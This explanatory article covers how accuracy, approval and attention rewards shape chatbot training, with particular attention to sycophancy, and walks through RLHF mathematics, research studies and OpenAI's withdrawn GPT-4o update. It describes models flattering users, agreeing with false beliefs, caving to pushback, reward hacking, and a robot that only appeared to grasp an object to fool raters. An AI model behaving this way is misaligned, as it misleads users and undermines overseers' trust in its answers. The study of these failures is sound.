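# Training AI models for accuracy or for user approval: how the choice of objective changes their behaviour

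## What do accuracy, approval and attention signals each reward?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. How a chatbot answers depends heavily on the last stages of its training, in which developers score each answer and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more common. The score is called the training signal, or reward. It can depend on whether an answer is correct (an accuracy signal), whether a person liked it (an approval signal), or what people did next, such as replying, returning or buying something (an attention signal). These signals often reward the same answers, since correct answers tend to please people and pleased people tend to come back. They diverge when the reader can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, or would rather hear the wrong one.

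### From raw text to a chatbot

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly guesses the next fragment of text in a huge collection, mostly from the web. After each guess, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next fragment more likely. The objective is to predict text, whether or not the result answers a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" straight after pretraining. It wrote "George W. Bush", then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3, a chatbot that the Allen Institute for AI built from the same model, gave only the name and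 the dates in office. Pretraining rewards accuracy only to the extent that the text is accurate, so it also rewards predicting a myth that thousands of pages repeat.

Fine-tuning on example answers comes next. People, or now often other models, write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to predict those answers fragment by fragment, as in pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. This gives the model one good answer per request, but no information about how much worse another answer would have been.

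In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high scorers more probable and the low scorers less so. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes one version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score, then divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and four of the sixteen are right, each right answer ends up with about +1.7 and each wrong one with about −0.6. If all sixteen score the same, the model learns nothing from that question.

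### Turning choices into a number

A computer can score arithmetic, but a person has to judge an essay, and reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can supply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore trained a second model, now called a reward model, to predict the judgments. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. The reward model learned scores that fitted those choices, and reinforcement learning used the predicted scores as its reward. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices. The judge spent less than an hour making them, while the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time.

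With language models the judge compares two answers to one prompt. The reward model reads the prompt and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects those numbers to choices:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma(r(y) - r(y')), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. To fit the scores, training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r(y_c) - r(y_r))$ over all the recorded pairs, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$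 is the one the rater rejected. This loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

This formula has no term for correctness. A true answer outscores a false one only to the extent that raters picked true answers, and raters don't always agree. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices about 72% of the time.

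A reward model is also only dependable on text that resembles what the raters compared. If training pushes far enough, it will turn up answers that score well for reasons no rater would endorse. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started as, and the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved between them. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (Some papers multiply the reward by the constant instead of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ has the opposite effect.) *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the exact solution for the idealised case, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its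 old probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. So if one answer's reward is half a point higher than another's, training multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.6 when $\beta$ is 1, and by 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1. This multiplier is the optimisation pressure. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it can't correct a reward that favours the wrong answer.

### Approval first, checkers later

The 2017 work concerned robots and games. From 2019 researchers applied the same idea to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022 InstructGPT set the standard recipe, in which developers train a model on example answers, train a reward model, and then apply reinforcement learning. Its raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be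 hard with modern deep learning*, had already named a worry about the method. In Cotra's analogy, an eight-year-old inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it, judging the candidates only by how they behave in a trial. Some are saints, some are schemers with plans of their own, and some are "sycophants", who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Accuracy signals spread later. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that rewards an answer only if a program confirms it. DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous two months later, and Lambert now counts it among the field's main areas of innovation.

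### Five sources of reward, from the answer key outwards

Of the three signals, an automatic checker's score depends most directly on whether the answer is correct. DeepSeek's model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, often a box, so that a rule could compare it with the answer key. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Once somebody has written the key, scoring another answer takes only computing time. But a checker gives full marks to bad reasoning that reaches the right number and to code that passes the tests but fails elsewhere. Most requests also have no answer key. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, while question answering and classification made up about 18%.

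An expert rater, such as a doctor reading a medical answer, can check claims that a program can't check against an answer key, and can also find faults in the reasoning. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree. In an earlier summarisation project, researchers comparing pairs of summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time, no more often than the InstructGPT contractors did.

A paid rater without special knowledge is cheaper per judgment, though Lambert still puts data budgets for this kind of training at $100,000 to $1 million. Such a rater judges how an answer looks. OpenAI's 2017 announcement describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Ouyang and colleagues point out that raters of text also have to guess what the user wanted, because they did not write the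 prompts. How much weight raters give to truth also depends on their instructions. The InstructGPT contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models.

Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes almost no effort, and users know what they wanted. But someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so her rating mostly reflects her impression of the reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, says thumbs data is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also says that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

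Attention signals, such as whether a user returns the next day, are cheap to log and plentiful, but they don't involve anyone judging the answer. People come back because the last reply worked, because it failed and they need another, or out of habit. Cotra describes a journalism model that is rewarded when many people read its articles and may learn to fabricate outrageous stories. Attention can also shape a product without being part of any reward. Before deciding whether to release a candidate model, OpenAI tests it on a small share of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns.

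This ordering holds best for questions that users can't check themselves. A programmer who runs the suggested code knows within seconds whether it works, so her thumbs-up or thumbs-down then carries much of the information a test suite would.

Products mix several signals because each leaves something out, and DeepSeek's two models make the reason fairly plain. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained only on automatic rewards, for correctness and for format. Its score on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its writing was hard to read and wandered between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1 the developers added two more terms:

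$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

The reasoning term came from the checkers. The language term was the share of words in the right language. It slightly lowered performance, but the developers kept it because people prefer readable text. The general term came largely from reward models. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model as a stand-in for human approval. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the preference-based rewards ran for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, meaning high scores without the quality they are supposed to measure. Lambert and colleagues found a milder form of this problem on school mathematics, where adding a reward model's scores to the verified ones gave noisier results than using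 the verified ones alone.

OpenAI says it trains its models on a mix of signals that covers correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model, so whoever sets them in effect decides how much accuracy counts against the other goals, whether or not they think of it that way.

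### One misconception, three replies

Suppose a parent writes, "I'm explaining to my daughter that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun then. Can you put that in simple words?" This belief is common but false. The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, and the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January. The model might agree and write the explanation, correct the parent and explain the tilt, or reply, "I am not sure what causes the seasons." The scores below are invented.

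| Reply | Accuracy: match with answer key | Approval: reward model | Attention: user back next day | Attention: further messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0 | 1.2 | 42% | 0.6 |
| Correction | 1 | 0.7 | 38% | 1.9 |
| "I am not sure" | 0 | −1.0 | 20% | 1.1 |

Under the answer key, only the correction earns credit, and an admission of ignorance scores the same as an error. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the approval scores imply that raters would choose the agreement over the correction 62% of the time. The gap depends on the raters, and those who knew some astronomy might well prefer the correction. Strong optimisation would turn even a small preference into a habit. The two attention columns favour different replies. A satisfied parent may return tomorrow but has no reason to write again today, whereas a correction invites a follow-up question and "I am not sure" forces her to ask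 again. A product that counted messages would favour the true reply here because it prompts more messages, not because it is true.

The agreeing reply looks like sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering a user's view or self-image when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. Whether it is sycophancy depends on what the model would have written if the parent had not hinted at an opinion. Shapira and colleagues exclude errors that a model makes even without such a hint. The reply is sycophantic if the model attributes the seasons to tilt when someone simply asks about them, but switches to distance for this parent. If it attributes them to distance both times, the reply is a factual error but not sycophancy.

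Three other words are easy to run together here:

- **Truthfulness** is saying what is true. The correction is truthful even if the model hit on it by luck.
- **Honesty** is saying what one believes. A model that has absorbed the distance myth and repeats it is honest and mistaken, while "I am not sure" is dishonest if the model does have an answer.
- **Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A model that attaches "90% sure" to a hundred answers, of which ninety are right, is well calibrated.

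Of these, honesty is the hardest to test, because testing it requires knowing what the model believes. Ouyang and colleagues decided they couldn't infer this, so they measured truthfulness instead. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained with both example answers and a reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approval. Still, training centred on an approval signal produced a model that made things up about half as often, with raters who had been instructed to care about truth.

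## Why does training on approval make a model agree with false beliefs?

InstructGPT's raters could mark down an invented fact if they noticed it. A false belief in the user's own message is harder to handle, because the rater has to notice that it is false and then prefer an answer that corrects it over a well-explained one that agrees. If raters fail to do this often enough, the reward model will score agreement above correction, and reinforcement learning will make agreement more common. There is decent evidence for each step, though it isn't equally strong. Models also agree with users before any training on approval, so that training can't be the whole explanation.

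### What raters prefer

Much of the early evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first measured sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

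"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human judgments encourage models to agree with users. It used 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with the other features held fixed. It predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No feature shifted the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances, so the raters rewarded two qualities that conflict when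 the user is wrong.

The team then tested whether the reward model behind Claude 2 scored agreement above correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and ranked their difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave that each was true. For each one, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the mistake. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

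The 95% figure probably overstates any preference for false answers. Each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, while the bare corrections gave no reasons, so the agreeing replies' polish must account for some of the gap. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison. In a related test, Claude 2's reward model selected the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its selections were sycophantic, against about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

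Human raters did better but had the same weakness. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the raters couldn't tell which reply was right.

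Recent work suggests that raters are less biased toward agreement than they seemed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, scored how agreeable each answer was in three collections of human comparisons. In the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points; the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set of judgments from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right, and in those cases it is good judgment. A reward model may still learn to favour agreement whether or not the user is right.

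### From a small tilt to a habit

A weak preference matters more than these figures suggest, because training compounds it. Shapira and colleagues worked out how. In their notation a larger $\beta$ means *more* optimisation pressure, the reverse of the previous section, so the reweighting rule given there becomes:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{\beta r(y)}\right]$$

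Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The share of agreeing answers after training is the average of $A\,e^{\beta r}$ under the starting model, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the original share leaves a covariance:

$$P_\beta(A=1) - P_{\text{base}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

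$Z$ is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers carry more weight than the others on average.

Suppose 30% of a model's starting answers agree with the user's error. The reward model scores agreement at 1.0 and correction at 0.5, and $\beta$ is 2.

| Answer | Starting share | Reward | Weight $e^{2r}$ | Share × weight | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 30% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 54% |
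| Correction | 70% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 46% |

Training raises the share of answers that agree with a false belief from under a third to more than half. If the two rewards are swapped, the same amount of training lowers it to about 14%. In this case, the reward determines whether optimisation increases or reduces agreement.

Strong optimization pressure can make a model agree with false beliefs much more often, even when raters only slightly prefer agreement. If raters choose agreement over correction 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a reward gap of about 0.2. With the pressure $\beta$ set to 10, that gap multiplies the odds of agreement by more than seven, which raises the probability of agreement from 30% to 76%.

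The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief before training. With only two kinds of answer, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the starting share of agreement and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the model almost always corrects the error. A model that starts at 1% agreement and gets the rewards in the table ends up below 3%. Approval training therefore does the most harm on questions where the model already gives a mix of both answers.

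When pressure is weak, the exponential is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the condition becomes much simpler:

$$P_\beta(A=1) - P_{\text{base}}(A=1) \approx \beta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

Now it's enough to compare the two average rewards. In the example, this predicts a rise of 21 points, close to the exact figure of 24. Under strong pressure, comparing averages can give the wrong prediction, because a few very high-scoring answers can carry most of the weight. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, so gentle training increases it. But at $\beta = 1$ each correction that scores 5 has a weight of 148, and agreement falls from 30% to about 7%.

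### Why counting votes isn't enough

Since the reward comes from human choices, it should be possible to tell from the choices which way it will tilt. Shapira and colleagues look only at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. (A choice between two agreeing answers can't reveal whether a rater prefers agreement.) For each mixed pair they convert the chance that raters pick the agreeing answer into log-odds, and then average over pairs:

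$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}})}{1 - P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}})}\right]$$

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to another equal the first response's reward minus the second's. If the formula fits the raters' choices exactly, $B$ equals the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction, and weak optimisation increases sycophancy when $B$ is positive. If the fit is imperfect, $B$ must exceed a margin that depends on the size of the errors before we can safely draw that conclusion.

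Raters can prefer agreement most of the time even when the average reward favours correction. Suppose that for nine in ten agreeing answers, raters prefer the answer to a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the votes. But the average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.405 + 0.1 \times (-4.595) \approx -0.09$, so the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins and the average reward favours correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreement wins nearly every vote.

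The example also works in reverse, which is more worrying. Raters could favour correction in most pairs and still produce a reward that favours agreement on average, if one correction in ten is so rude or garbled that it almost always loses. But in both versions the effect disappears well before $\beta$ reaches 1, because training removes nearly all the terrible answers and the outcome then depends on how the ordinary ones compare. For heavily optimised models, the vote count may therefore be a better guide than the theorem implies.

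### What public reward models do

Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models meet the theory's condition. They took factual questions from the benchmark of Sharma and colleagues and added a mistaken suggestion or "Are you sure?" to them. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.

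So on most prompts the reward favoured correction. The researchers next tested the effect of stronger optimisation using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest scorer. A larger N means stronger optimisation. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, even though the procedure and the reward model were the same.

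The overall result depends on how many prompts are in each of the two groups and how large the gaps are. Across the full set of prompts, a public chatbot was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. Anthropic's earlier results were also mixed. Best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion, but reinforcement learning with the same reward model made Claude 2 more likely to tailor its feedback to what the user hoped to hear.

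The 30 to 40% figure is rough. The instructions for the agreeing answers also told the model not to admit that the user might be wrong, which probably made those answers sound warmer and more confident. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have given higher scores to that style. Also, not every question in the benchmark involves a false belief. In one of the four example prompts they print, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The best-of-N result is more reliable because a different model wrote those answers without any such instructions.

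### A penalty for agreement

If the reward for agreement is too high, the obvious remedy is to lower it, and the algebra gives the amount. Subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Their average weight drops from $m_1$ to $e^{-\beta\lambda} m_1$. Agreement keeps its starting share if this equals $m_0$, which gives

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

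In the worked example, $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(7.39/2.72) = 0.5$. With this penalty, agreement and correction both score 0.5, so training leaves agreement at 30%. Where the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero and training can still reduce agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting model is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all models that agree with the error no more often than the starting model did. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what else the raters taught.

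This requires a reliable detector of agreement. The detector could be another language model or a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. But agreement is hard to detect, because people often imply their views instead of stating them, and an answer can endorse a view by what it leaves out. Training the model to score well will also favor agreeing answers that the detector misses.

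The penalty applies only to prompts whose implied belief is false, so somebody has to know which beliefs are false, a requirement that gets less attention in the paper. If developers knew this for every prompt, they could largely reward accuracy directly. The penalty is therefore most useful where they can build a training set of known misconceptions and hope that the effect carries over to other prompts, though no proof shows that it will. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who lowered sycophancy by subtracting a similar agreement score from the reward, but did so in best-of-N selection rather than in training.

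### Raters who wrote the question

Raters may favour agreement because they like the more supportive answer, whatever they believe themselves, or because they share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues reason that a shared mistake is most likely when the rater and the user are the same person. They conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will produce a more sycophantic reward, and a more sycophantic model, than independent raters would.

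The parent who thinks that summer comes from being closer to the Sun would mark the agreeing reply as correct, while a stranger has at least some chance of knowing about the tilt of the Earth's axis. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up buttons are more likely than paid raters to teach a model to agree with false beliefs. The crowdworkers who judged Anthropic's 266 misconceptions were not the people who held them, so that experiment may understate how often users would have voted for agreement. But if half the population believes a myth, about half of the independent raters will too.

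Nobody has tested the conjecture directly by having users and strangers rate the same answers to the same prompts. The Meta study provides some indirect evidence. On false claims about moral or personal matters, the preference for agreeable answers was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on replies to their own prompts, compared with 3.4 points in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the three projects also gave raters different tasks and examples, so any of these differences could explain the contrast. Across all claims, the Anthropic crowdworkers also favoured agreement slightly more than the Arena visitors did.

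### Was the model sycophantic already?

The penalty in the worked example brings agreement back down to 30%, but no lower. Approval training did not cause this remaining agreement, which some researchers think is most of the problem.

In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions users had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported that larger versions of Google's PaLM models were more sycophantic, and that training on instructions increased sycophancy further. But OpenAI's pretrained models showed little or no sycophancy when a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests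 on them.

Several research groups have since tested openly published models at each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against blaming approval. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on three model families, for nine comparisons in total. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training, the next stage. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. On requests for personal advice, Tülu 3's sycophancy score rose from 47.5% straight after pretraining to 74.5% after training on example answers, then was 73.7% after preference training.

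Part of the disagreement comes from treating different behaviours as one. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. In some runs, the prompt already contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model shifted towards the claim, and shifted further when it came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. The models presumably learned this from their training text, since in most documents an expert's statement is a good clue to what follows. In other runs, the user objected after the model had answered. The pretrained models they could measure mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version abandoned them more often. Preference training did not always increase this tendency. Tülu 3 gave in less often after preference training than it had after the earlier training on example answers,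 whereas OLMo 2, another open model, gave in more often after every stage.

Average scores can also hide the effects of preference training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lineages through 741 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model at different points in its training. Most lineages gave in to users before the later stages began, and those stages raised the average in some and lowered it in others. But the later stages largely determined which questions a model gave in on. In six finished models examined closely, the checkpoint saved after preference training predicted those questions well, while the pretrained model predicted them poorly. The covariance result implies roughly this pattern when the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others. A preference stage that leaves the average unchanged may still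 make the model much worse on particular questions.

Sometimes the average changes a lot too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked OLMo 3 factual questions and then challenged its correct answers. The model abandoned those answers 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 percentage points at the same stage of the same model, but they used different questions and more elaborate objections, and the starting rate was 60%. The measured effect of preference training evidently depends a lot on the test.

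In OLMo 3, the sycophancy came from which models wrote the training answers, not from a preference for agreement in the data. Blank and colleagues found that the chosen answers agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. But in about half the data, a large model had written every chosen answer and a small model every rejected one, and the large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. The trained model picked up this difference from text that showed no sign of it. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate at which it gave in fell to 0.6%. Preference training can therefore cause sycophancy that counting false endorsements in the training pairs would not detect.

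These results are weaker evidence about human approval than the argument over them suggests, because human raters had almost no part in the preference data. A GPT model chose the preferred answers for Tülu 3 and about half of those for OLMo 3. For most of the rest, OLMo 3's developers labelled the larger model's answer as the better one. The studies show that the preference stage is often not the main source of sycophancy in such models, but they can't rule out human approval as a cause in models trained on it. Claude 2 is a closer test, since its reward model used human comparisons of helpfulness. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and some forms of sycophancy then increased. Sharma and colleagues add that a reward model which strongly disfavoured sycophancy should have trained it out, whatever its origin, and Claude 2's did not.

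Human approval may also influence a model earlier than these comparisons can detect. Many of the example answers used to train the open models came from commercial chatbots that had already gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues say their method can't identify that influence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow a model whose example answers and comparisons both came from people.

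## What happened when companies trained chatbots on what users liked?

Ordinary users supplied little of the preference data behind the open models, but they have directly shaped some commercial chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. Meta spent more than a year making the AI characters on its social apps more engaging, and mostly succeeded. Both companies published accounts of their work, but neither shows how training for approval by itself affected truthfulness, because OpenAI changed several things at once and Meta mainly tracked how much people chatted.

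### The update that won its tests

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes separately and combining them. The April update included new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Engineers made many versions, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

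HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and its praise was over the top. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before launch. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but they weren't explicitly checking for sycophancy.

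The doubters had no measurement to set against the good results because OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's public rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, but the safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for harm by malicious users. OpenAI released HH because the people who tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The new reward and the A/B test both measured whether users liked the answers, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both.

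The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

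OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back only as far as GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI says it introduced the extra thumbs reward in the April update, so that reward can't explain how GG behaved.

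### Several causes at once

OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that in combination they may have contributed to the sycophancy. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It didn't say what the primary signal was. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

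In this invented example, three changes that would each be harmless alone add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.6 above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply 0.8 higher. Each change moves 15% of the total weight from the primary signal to user feedback. The last column applies the exponential rule from the previous section, with the optimisation pressure $\beta$ set to 10.

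| Changes made | Weight on primary signal | Candid reply's lead | Odds of flattery multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| Any one | 85% | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Any two | 70% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| All three | 55% | −0.03 | 1.35 |

An engineer who tested each change alone would still see training nearly eliminate flattery, but with all three together, training makes flattery slightly more common than at the start. This only illustrates how OpenAI's explanation could be true, because the real changes to memory and data weren't simple shifts in weighting.

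Other accounts blame feedback more directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It's unclear how long a term would be enough, since HH had also brought people back more often from day to day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that an OpenAI employee said on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

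The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published what he said was the prompt behind the update, which included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, some of the flattery came from written instructions rather than any reward. OpenAI says its change to the prompt on Sunday night quickly reduced much of the harm. But this doesn't show that the original prompt caused the flattery, because an instruction can suppress a habit that training has created.

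### Millions of comparisons a day

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on user feedback long before April 2025. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. According to the full text, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices in training. These users had usually written the question themselves, and Shapira and colleagues expected this to produce more sycophancy.

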